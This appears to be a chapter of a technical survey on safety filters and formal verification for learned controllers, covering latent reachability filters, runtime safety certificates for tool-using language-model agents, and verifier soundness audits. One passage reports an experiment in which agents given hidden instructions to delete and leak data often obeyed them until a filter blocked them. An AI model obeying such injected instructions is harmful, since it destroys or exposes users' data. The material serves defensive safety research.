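Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, run Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a learned plant. They call the result a latent safety filter and build it in four steps:

1. Learn a world model. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers *z*, the latent state. Another network predicts the next latent state from *z* and the robot's action.
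2. Learn a failure classifier. People label the images in which something has gone wrong, and a network ℓ(z) learns to output negative numbers for those images and positive numbers for the rest.
3. Compute a value function V(z) by reinforcement learning, as for a known plant, but with the world model's predictions in place of the plant's equations.
4. Filter the robot's actions. If V is above a small margin at the next state predicted for the proposed action, the robot carries the action out. Otherwise the action with the highest value replaces it.

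The value function can detect a failure earlier than the classifier. In one simulated task, an arm has to pull a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. During a recorded failure, the value function became negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier became negative only at step 28, when they had fallen.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables, using a grid solution as the known answer. The filter, which worked from images and the car's heading, wrongly marked 0.3 per cent of all states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. Its escape policy kept the car safe in 240 of 250 runs, all begun from states where the exact controller could keep it safe.

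In 50 runs of the block task, a policy trained with a penalty for toppling still knocked over a red block 18 times. With the filter, it knocked one over 10 times, and its success rate rose from 64 to 80 per cent. With so few runs, chance could explain part of the difference.

For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories of a real arm, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. They tested the filter on a deliberately bad policy, trained to lift the bag by its closed end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out. A well-trained policy lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer than the bags in the recordings.

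None of the four steps is sound. The encoder can discard something that matters, the world model can predict the wrong outcome, the classifier can miss a failure, and reinforcement learning can learn a wrong value function. Any of these errors can make a dangerous action look safe. Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation lacks formal assurances, and that even a perfect solution would avoid failure only in the robot's "representation of the world".

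### What the encoder discards

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied a ball that must reach a goal in a simulated maze without touching the walls or a block. The encoder receives the ball's position and speed directly, but the block appears only in the camera images. They trained the world model to predict its own next latent state, which doesn't force the encoder to keep the block's position.

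The encoder discarded the block's position. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block is, so that the same action is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other. A filter that used the world model's latent state classified both scenes in every pair the same way. A better value function could not fix this, because its inputs for the two scenes are almost identical.

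An average error rate can hide the problem. Mootz and colleagues used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2 per cent of dangerous actions. They compared the filter on the world model's latent state with one that has a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels:

| | World model's encoder | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% |
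| Accepted when the block causes the danger | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 16% |
| Goals reached with the filter on | 39% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of its goals, but 48 per cent of its runs ended in a collision. The separate encoder cut the collision rate to 7 per cent. These results come from a single simulated maze. The 2 per cent target applies to random actions like those in the recordings, not to the actions a planner proposes.

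### When the world model is wrong

A world model can also make wrong predictions where it has no data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a car drives towards an obstacle, but no recording shows a car entering it. The world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so a value function trained on such predictions marks the approach as safe.

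Seo and colleagues train several networks to make the same prediction and measure how much they disagree. If the disagreement *u* exceeds a threshold ε, the predicted state counts as a failure, whatever the classifier's output:

new margin = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The filter then steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. They tested it on a simulated block-pulling task with 1,000 starting positions. The task policy failed in 41 per cent of runs on its own, in 30 per cent with an ordinary latent filter and in 20 per cent with the new one. The new filter overrode about 38 per cent of actions, compared with 7 per cent for the ordinary filter. It also had fewer failures than the ordinary filter when a real arm replayed 50 recorded attempts at the block-stacking game Jenga that had brought the tower down.

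Seo and colleagues calibrate ε on familiar data, so the method's statistical guarantee limits how often the filter flags familiar predictions as unfamiliar, but not how many wrong predictions go undetected.

Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a slippery patch in front of a simulated car, which made the car move 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' predictions kept agreeing until the car crashed.

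Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. After each step, they compare the latent state that the world model predicted with the one that the encoder computes from the new image. Recent errors set a radius *q*, and the filter uses the lowest value it can find within that distance of the next prediction ẑ:

V̄(ẑ) = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

This does not give a sound bound, although it resembles the worst-case reasoning of a sound method. The radius depends on past errors, so it grows only after the car has reached the slippery patch. The search for the lowest value uses gradient steps, which can miss the true minimum. A sound method would need a proven lower bound.

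Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the bound is weak over short runs. With the settings from their robot experiment and a run of 100 steps, about seven seconds, it is 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.17 = 0.62. The theorem therefore guarantees, with 75 per cent probability, only that the error exceeds the radius in at most 62 per cent of the steps. It also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts overriding actions.

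The filter did better in practice than this bound suggests. Cao and Bansal replayed successful and failed attempts under four filters, in 480 runs on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter rescued twice as many failed attempts as the best of the others. They describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees.

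### Instructions in words

A safety filter trained to avoid spills has to be retrained to avoid breakages instead. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train one filter that takes the constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". In one simulated task, an arm has to move a block to a goal region while avoiding the named objects. Without the filter, the task controller, which ignores the sentence, always reached the goal but collided with a named object in 76 per cent of 50 scenes. With the filter, collisions fell to 46 per cent and task success to 40 per cent.

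The collision rate was also 46 per cent when the filter received the exact position of every object instead of images, though task success rose to 60 per cent. This suggests that most of the remaining collisions come from the learned value function or its escape policy rather than from perception errors.

The filter did respond to the wording. When the controller aimed for an object that the sentence didn't mention, the arm touched it in 74 per cent of runs, compared with 26 per cent when the sentence named the object. With objects that were not in the training data, the figures were 60 and 52 per cent, so the filter distinguished much less between named and unnamed objects.

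Training still needs a function that detects when the constraint is violated. Tabbara and colleagues used exact distances from the simulator because vision-language models, which answer questions about images, were too unreliable. They tested eleven of these models on 250 images of failures and 250 safe images. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95 per cent of the safe images but only 56 per cent of the failures. If it labelled failures for training, the value function would learn to treat many of them as safe. Tabbara and colleagues say that their filter does not guarantee that the robot obeys the sentence.

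### Language models that act

A language model that buys things or runs commands also forms a closed loop with its surroundings. Most safety checks on such models block outputs they classify as harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that blocking is not enough, because if a model steers a car towards an obstacle and then refuses to answer, the car will still crash. They train a small language model to estimate the value function and to choose a recovery action when the proposed action is unsafe.

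Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, use a much simpler description of the system, which lets them compute a bound instead of training an estimate. The two studies fill in the parts of a reachability problem as follows:

| Test | State | Action | Failure set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, Pandya and colleagues | text describing the car and obstacles | steer left, right or straight | hitting an obstacle or leaving the road |
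| Shopping, Pandya and colleagues | text of a web page | change the shopping cart | cart total above the budget |
| File system, Baheri and Wei | a few true-or-false facts | type of command | irreversible harm |

In the driving test, Pandya and colleagues' model reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A version given the exact state failed in 13.2 per cent, and GPT-5, with little time to reason and no special training, failed in 59.4 per cent. The trained model overestimated its ability to recover. It had classified as unsafe only 56 per cent of the actions after which its recovery policy failed.

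The shopping test used only eight starting carts, and the model could remove up to five items to bring each cart below $50. It succeeded with seven carts, as did GPT-4o. The same small model without the safety training succeeded with five. In another test, the model advised a simulated driver, and failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. The prompt already contained the correct manoeuvre, though, so this test measured how well the model could persuade the driver. Pandya and colleagues note that their training needs a simulator that reliably reports the outcome of each action, which many applications don't have.

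### A bound for any language model

Baheri and Wei's file-system test reduces the whole conversation between a language model and its tools to a few facts, such as whether the model is in a protected directory and whether it has confirmation for a change. The actions are command types such as "read", "write" and "delete", plus "halt", which hands control to a person. A filter lists the actions allowed in each state.

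They then compute an upper bound on the probability of harm within *k* steps. The bound starts at 1 in harmful states and 0 elsewhere, and each further step applies

Vₖ(s) = max over a and p of Σ p(s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′)

where *a* is any allowed command and *p* is any set of outcome probabilities consistent with past logs. A high value is now bad. The language model takes the role of the opponent, since the formula assumes that it always chooses the most dangerous command the filter allows. The bound therefore holds for every language model behind the filter, and replacing the model doesn't require a new computation.

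The set of plausible probabilities is larger when there is less data. Suppose there are 96 combinations of state and command, each with two possible outcomes, and we want 95 per cent confidence overall. If a command has had the same outcome in all 4,000 logged uses that the calculation counts, the other outcome could still have a probability of up to about 3.2 per cent. If there is too little data on a command in some state, any of its listed outcomes could have any probability, so the filter blocks the command there if one of those outcomes could lead to harm.

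The sandbox logs came from a competent agent and contained no examples of the dangerous routes. A method that relied on the observed frequencies certified zero risk and blocked nothing, so an adversary could cause harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter blocked the dangerous routes while forbidding only 4.2 per cent of the combinations.

They then ran seven controllers through the filter for 150 episodes each. Six were small language models at different settings, and 39 of each controller's 150 episodes included hidden instructions to delete and leak data. Without the filter, the worst controller caused harm in 84.7 per cent of its episodes, but with it, no harm occurred in any of the 1,050 episodes. The largest model had followed the hidden instructions in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. The filter blocked these attempts, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3 per cent.

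This certificate is more rigorous than those of the latent filters, but it depends on engineers listing every fact that affects what a command does next and every possible outcome of each command. Baheri and Wei can test the list against logs, and their test detected the gap when they deleted the fact that records confirmation. Passing the test doesn't prove that the list is complete. The certificate also covers only the harm that they defined, which in their sandbox excludes writing the wrong contents into a file when the model has confirmation.

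### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

Some researchers want to extend guarantees of this kind to much more capable AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes doing this with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

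The proof may establish a probability instead of certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a range of world models, from black boxes learned from data to models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws. A latent safety filter uses a world model near the black-box end of this range and has no proof. Baheri and Wei's filter has all three parts, on a very small scale.

Dalrymple also directed Safeguarded AI, a research programme based on this idea at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Under its plan, AI would help experts write a model of a particular domain, such as an electricity grid, and then produce a controller and a proof about the controller. This would avoid having to verify the AI system itself, which could be much larger than the controller.

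Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that such proofs are about symbols and can't provide strong guarantees about the physical world. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for example, we would need an accurate model of the human body, which nobody has. Even with a good model, we would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions to make a prediction.

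The specification is just as difficult. Manganaris and colleagues point out that the aim of making a system behave "as desired" is ambiguous until someone defines the desired behaviour formally. They give the example of a robot in an office building that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. In temporal logic, with □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", this becomes

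□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(busy ⇒ ¬C) ∧ ◇B

where O₁, O₂, C and B mean that the robot is in the corresponding room. The formula is precise because someone has already decided what counts as being in a room and what counts as busy. "Do not manipulate the user" has no such definition. Even the shopping test's specification leaves out most of what the user wants, since an agent that removes the most important items can still meet the budget.

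One reply to Dickson's objection is to claim a narrower guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues already state the guarantee relative to a world model, and a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. A rule that no payment may exceed a limit, or that no command may delete a backup, is useful even if it leaves out other harms. Engineers can also restrict the environment so that a simple model is accurate, for example with a sandbox that offers only six commands, though nobody can restrict a public conversation this way. These replies are convincing for particular tools and machines, but they don't answer the objection for an AI system that can talk to anyone and act on the open internet, where a harmful effect may pass through people and events that no model includes.

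### AI-written proofs

Another reply is that AI can do much of the formal work. Fortnow reported that OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 came with a proof that Lean, a proof-checking program, had verified. With such programs, we don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. For control loops, AI could search for invariant sets, find tighter bounds for a particular network, or write proofs that would take too long by hand. AI can also translate a written requirement into temporal logic, but a person still has to judge whether the formula expresses what was meant.

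A proof checker confirms only that a theorem follows from its assumptions. If an AI system proves that the braking car stops in time, the proof still doesn't cover ice more slippery than its disturbance limits allow. AI can also help improve the model by looking for mismatches between the model and driving data or by suggesting new tests, but these methods provide empirical evidence, which can be wrong or incomplete.

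Proofs that take less work can still help indirectly. Engineers sometimes choose narrow disturbance limits or simplified equations because the analysis fails without them. With a better prover, they could allow for more uncertainty, and the wider model would be more likely to cover the real system's behavior. But if the model allows ice to remove all of the car's braking, no controller can guarantee a stop. To choose a realistic limit, someone has to measure how slippery the roads get.

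## Audits of the guarantees

Nearly every proof described so far treats the network's arithmetic as exact. But a deployed controller usually computes with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it must round the results of most operations.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and a neuron has to add 1,000, 4 and −1,000. If the machine adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then subtracts 1,000 and gets 0. If it adds 1,000 and −1,000 first, it gets 4. Real hardware has the same problem with larger numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216.

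Verifiers that allow for rounding usually round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For example, a verifier might compute 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 with three significant digits. If it works from left to right, its range is 1,000 to 1,010 after the first step and 0 to 10 after the second, which includes both possible results, 0 and 4. If it cancels the two 1,000s first, nothing needs rounding and the range contains only 4. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but a chip that works from left to right outputs 0, which is outside that range.

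Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier bounds the output that exact arithmetic would give, while a practically sound one bounds every output that the deployed network can produce. They proved that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness for interval, zonotope and CROWN-style bounds. They also tested eight verifiers on deliberately constructed networks, and all eight could be made to prove properties that the deployed network may not have.

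Interval bounds are sound in practice if the verifier adds numbers in the same order as the deployed network, with the same precision and rounding. That order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. On a parallel processor, it can change from run to run. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. Developers can force a fixed order, but according to *TAO* (2025) this slows computation and takes engineering effort.

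Rounding can also break a function's mathematical properties. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as *x* grows. Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at *x* = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger *x*.

### How much rounding matters

Floating-point errors are tiny for ordinary networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured their effect on a certifier from Tobler and colleagues' *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025). The certifier computes a constant L that limits how fast the gap between the highest class score and any other can shrink as the input changes. If the gap is larger than Lε, every input within distance ε of the original gets the same classification.

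Tobler and colleagues proved their program correct and made it compute with exact fractions, but the proof assumes that the network also computes exactly. Murray found false certificates on all three of their image classifiers. For networks trained in the ordinary way, these were for distances of at most about two millionths. A search of the test images found none at the distances used in practice, 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, which reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. Repeating the search turned up 24, 204 and 370 false certificates on the three networks.

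Murray's own certifier also computes a bound E on the rounding error for every input within the distance ε, and requires the gap to exceed Lε + E. On five of six networks, this lowered the share of certified inputs by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points. On the sixth, a classifier of small colour photographs, the share fell from 46 to 19 per cent, or to 33 per cent when the certifier could also use measurements from a more precise run of the network. These figures are for 32-bit arithmetic. With 64 bits, allowing for rounding did not lower the share, and with 16 bits the certifier could not certify any inputs.

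A controller that runs in 64-bit arithmetic should therefore lose little from a sound treatment of rounding. In a control loop, we can also treat the rounding error as part of the disturbance. If a proof shows that rounding changes the braking car's command by at most 0.001 m/s², we can widen the disturbance limit from 0.5 to 0.501 m/s² and repeat the analysis. The longest stopping distance grows by about 7 millimetres.

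Collision-avoidance networks need more care because they choose the advisory with the best score. When two scores are almost equal, a tiny rounding error can change the advisory, so a sound analysis has to treat both advisories as possible.

Integer controllers avoid most floating-point rounding errors. In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025), the only floating-point step converts the input to integers. Integer addition is exact unless it overflows, so the order of additions doesn't change the result. The verifier has to analyse the integer network rather than the original, but *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that verifying such networks is still in NP for linear specifications.

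Program verifiers can also check the code that runs on the chip. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose verifiers on 912 neural-network programs with known answers. On average the tools answered 11 per cent correctly and 3 per cent wrongly, and reached no verdict on the rest. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, but one tool declared ten unsafe programs safe. Of the 296 programs with networks from reinforcement learning, CBMC solved 80 and the other tools solved none.

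The verifier's own calculations also need protection from rounding errors. Murray says that CORA, NNV and α,β-CROWN assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own computations. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) describes a more careful verifier, which checks certificates that a system's trajectories converge. It may use ordinary arithmetic to reject a certificate, but it accepts one only on the basis of bounds rounded outward.

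### Bugs in the verifiers

A verifier can also contain ordinary programming errors. These are hard to notice on difficult problems because nobody knows the right answer. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the first tool may be better than the others or wrong. In the 2023 network competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of vision transformers, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of issues with an external solver.

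Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a test with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting the usual searches for counterexamples. They kept 206 problems in which even strong searches missed the chosen input. Any tool that reports a proof for one of these problems is wrong.

Three established verifiers produced false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each produced ten in one of their two modes, and the 2023 version of Marabou produced 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced none, but neither supports the two vision transformers in the test.

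The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the mean of each patch. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds, without warning, when the window moved by a different distance. Its developers have fixed the error, and both verifiers now use the corrected version. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in its interaction with the solver Gurobi, but the cause is still unknown.

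In this case, two verifiers agreed and were both wrong because they shared a library, auto_LiRPA. CROWN-Reach also uses it. The bug probably didn't affect CROWN-Reach's results in the closed-loop competition, where no controller is described as having pooling layers, but an error in a more common operation could affect them.

Passing SoundnessBench is only weak evidence of soundness, since a tool also passes if it returns "unknown". α,β-CROWN, for example, reached no verdict on any of the 20 vision-transformer problems. Zhou and colleagues also included ordinary problems so that developers couldn't assume every proof was wrong. Developers could assume this for the version in the 2025 network competition, because Kaulen and colleagues state in its description that every problem has a counterexample.

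The competition also records errors on its other problems. Ladner and colleagues report these totals for the main track in 2026:

| Tool | Problems solved | Wrong results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |

The last column counts both false proofs and cases in which a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample. A zero means only that the organisers recorded no errors, since a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds the counterexample. Even so, the result for vibecheck, which its team wrote with an AI coding agent, shows that AI-written verifiers can do well by this measure.

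Rounding also complicates scoring. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could prove the exact property while another reported a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If it meets the output condition only to within 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the organisers no longer use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

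### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier is easier to trust if it also outputs a proof that a much simpler program can check. For linear constraints, the proof can be a short list of multipliers. The two-neuron network from the chapter on output bounds has to keep *y* at or below 2.1. In the part where its first neuron is on, the verifier found that y ≤ 2x₂, and x₂ is at most 1. A violation would therefore have to satisfy

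y − 2x₂ ≤ 0,  x₂ ≤ 1,  −y < −2.1

Multiplying these inequalities by 1, 2 and 1 and adding them gives 0 < −0.1, which is impossible. The multipliers are the certificate. A checker only has to repeat the sum with exact fractions, so it doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers or whether it rounded. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) builds proofs for whole networks from certificates of this kind.

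The checker also has to confirm that the inequalities describe the network correctly and that the parts cover every case. A checker with its own definition of average pooling would have caught the error in auto_LiRPA, but one that used the library's definition would have repeated it.

The verifier Marabou can produce proofs, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a checker for them that uses exact arithmetic. The checker's developers formally verified only its core. Branch and bound can produce very large proofs because it splits the problem into parts and each part needs its own proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary steps, which adds 7 to 20 per cent to the verifier's running time. The method in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) saves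 work by proving the property for a simplified network and then proving that the simplification is sound.

*TorchLean* (2026) defines the network inside the proof assistant Lean and uses that definition both to run the network and to compute its bounds. This removes the risk that the verifier interprets a saved network file differently from the software that runs it. Such tools are not yet standard. Zhou and colleagues note that proof production works only with the verifiers built for it, and Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

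A formally verified tool can also have unverified parts. Murray proved the theory of the rounding-aware certifier in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is separate, unverified Python code.

### The wrong control loop

Even a checked proof can be about a different control loop from the one in use. On the single-pendulum benchmark, three tools proved a property with sampled feedback, but immrax refuted the same property with continuous feedback.

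The pendulum starts at an angle of 1.0 to 1.175 radians, moving outward at up to 0.2 radians per second. Its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. Sasaki and colleagues show a simulation with continuous feedback that starts from the largest angle and speed and misses the 0.5-second deadline. The pendulum also violates the requirement in CLIPPER's discrete-time version. Before using any of these verdicts, an engineer has to find out the real controller's timing, including sensor and computing delays, which none of the three models contains.

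Another immrax result is reported inconsistently. In the attitude-control benchmark, a rotating body must not enter an unsafe set within three seconds. The results table marks this as falsified, while the text states that the immrax team verified it. The discussion of the results agrees with the table, listing attitude control among the benchmarks where continuous feedback can change the outcome. The benchmark's description adds to the confusion by stating that the aim is to show that the specification does *not* hold. The organisers have published the code, so rerunning immrax should show which result is correct.

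The same report describes VerticalCAS as issuing advisories to climb at 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound and almost certainly should be feet per minute. This error probably doesn't change the verdicts, because the aircraft are closest when the descent stops, before the climb reaches either speed. A similar error in another system could make a correct proof useless.

### Disturbance limits that are too small

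Ice that reduces braking by 3 m/s² far exceeds the car's disturbance limit of 0.5 m/s². On that ice, a car commanded to brake at 6 m/s² needs 70 metres to stop from 20.5 m/s, and it may have only 50.

Instead of checking one limit, engineers can look for the largest disturbance at which the proof still succeeds. For the car this is about 1.8 m/s², since

20.5² / (2 × (6 − 1.8)) ≈ 50 metres

They can compare this figure with measurements from real roads. Julian and Kochenderfer did something similar for VerticalCAS when they widened the range of pilot accelerations until the proof failed. The measurements have to cover the conditions in which the car will drive, since a thousand test drives on dry roads provide little evidence about icy ones.

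Widening the disturbance limit is a poor way to account for a mistake in the model's equations. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, but the model assumes they respond at once. To cover the delay as a disturbance, we would have to allow a loss of deceleration of at least 6 m/s². Because a disturbance can last for the whole run, the analysis would then include cars that never slow down. If we add the delay to the model instead, the car travels 6.2 metres further and stops within 44.4 metres, so the proof still succeeds.

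Conformance checking can reveal such a delay only if the delay appears in the recorded runs. Checks on the image generators that stand in for cameras have the same limit.

### Checking the model while the system runs

A monitor can compare the real system with the model during operation, for example by checking whether the measured state lies inside the reachable set computed in advance. This check can miss a fault because the set covers many starting states. The car's set after one second includes speeds from 11 to 15 m/s and distances from about 32 to 37 metres. A car that starts 52 metres from the obstacle at 19.5 m/s and decelerates at only 5 m/s² is 35 metres away after one second, travelling at 14.5 m/s. This state is inside the set, even though the car's braking fell short by 1 m/s², twice the permitted limit.

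A more sensitive monitor predicts the next speed reading from the latest one. With a braking command of 6 m/s², the speed should fall by 0.55 to 0.65 m/s in 0.1 seconds. If each reading can be wrong by 0.02 m/s, the measured fall should be between 0.51 and 0.69 m/s. A measured fall outside this range proves that one of the model's assumptions is false or that the sensor is less accurate than specified.

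This test is certain to detect a braking shortfall above 1.3 m/s² within one step. Smaller shortfalls can be indistinguishable from sensor error. Comparing readings one second apart lowers the threshold to about 0.58 m/s², because the effect of the shortfall grows with time while the sensor error doesn't.

After an alarm, the car needs a backup action that works without the broken assumption. Suppose it starts 50 metres away at 20.5 m/s, the ice takes 3 m/s² off any braking command, and the backup commands the full 8 m/s²:

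| Time of alarm | Speed | Distance left | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 20.2 m/s | 48.0 m | 40.8 m |
| 1 second | 17.5 m/s | 31.0 m | 30.6 m |
| 2 seconds | 14.5 m/s | 15.0 m | 21.0 m |

The one-step test detects this ice at 0.1 seconds, which leaves enough room. An alarm after two seconds would be too late.

The monitor can detect ice only once the car is on it. If the car reaches the ice with just enough room to stop on a dry road, even an immediate alarm won't prevent a collision. To prevent one, the car would have to detect the ice ahead or approach slowly enough to stop on it.
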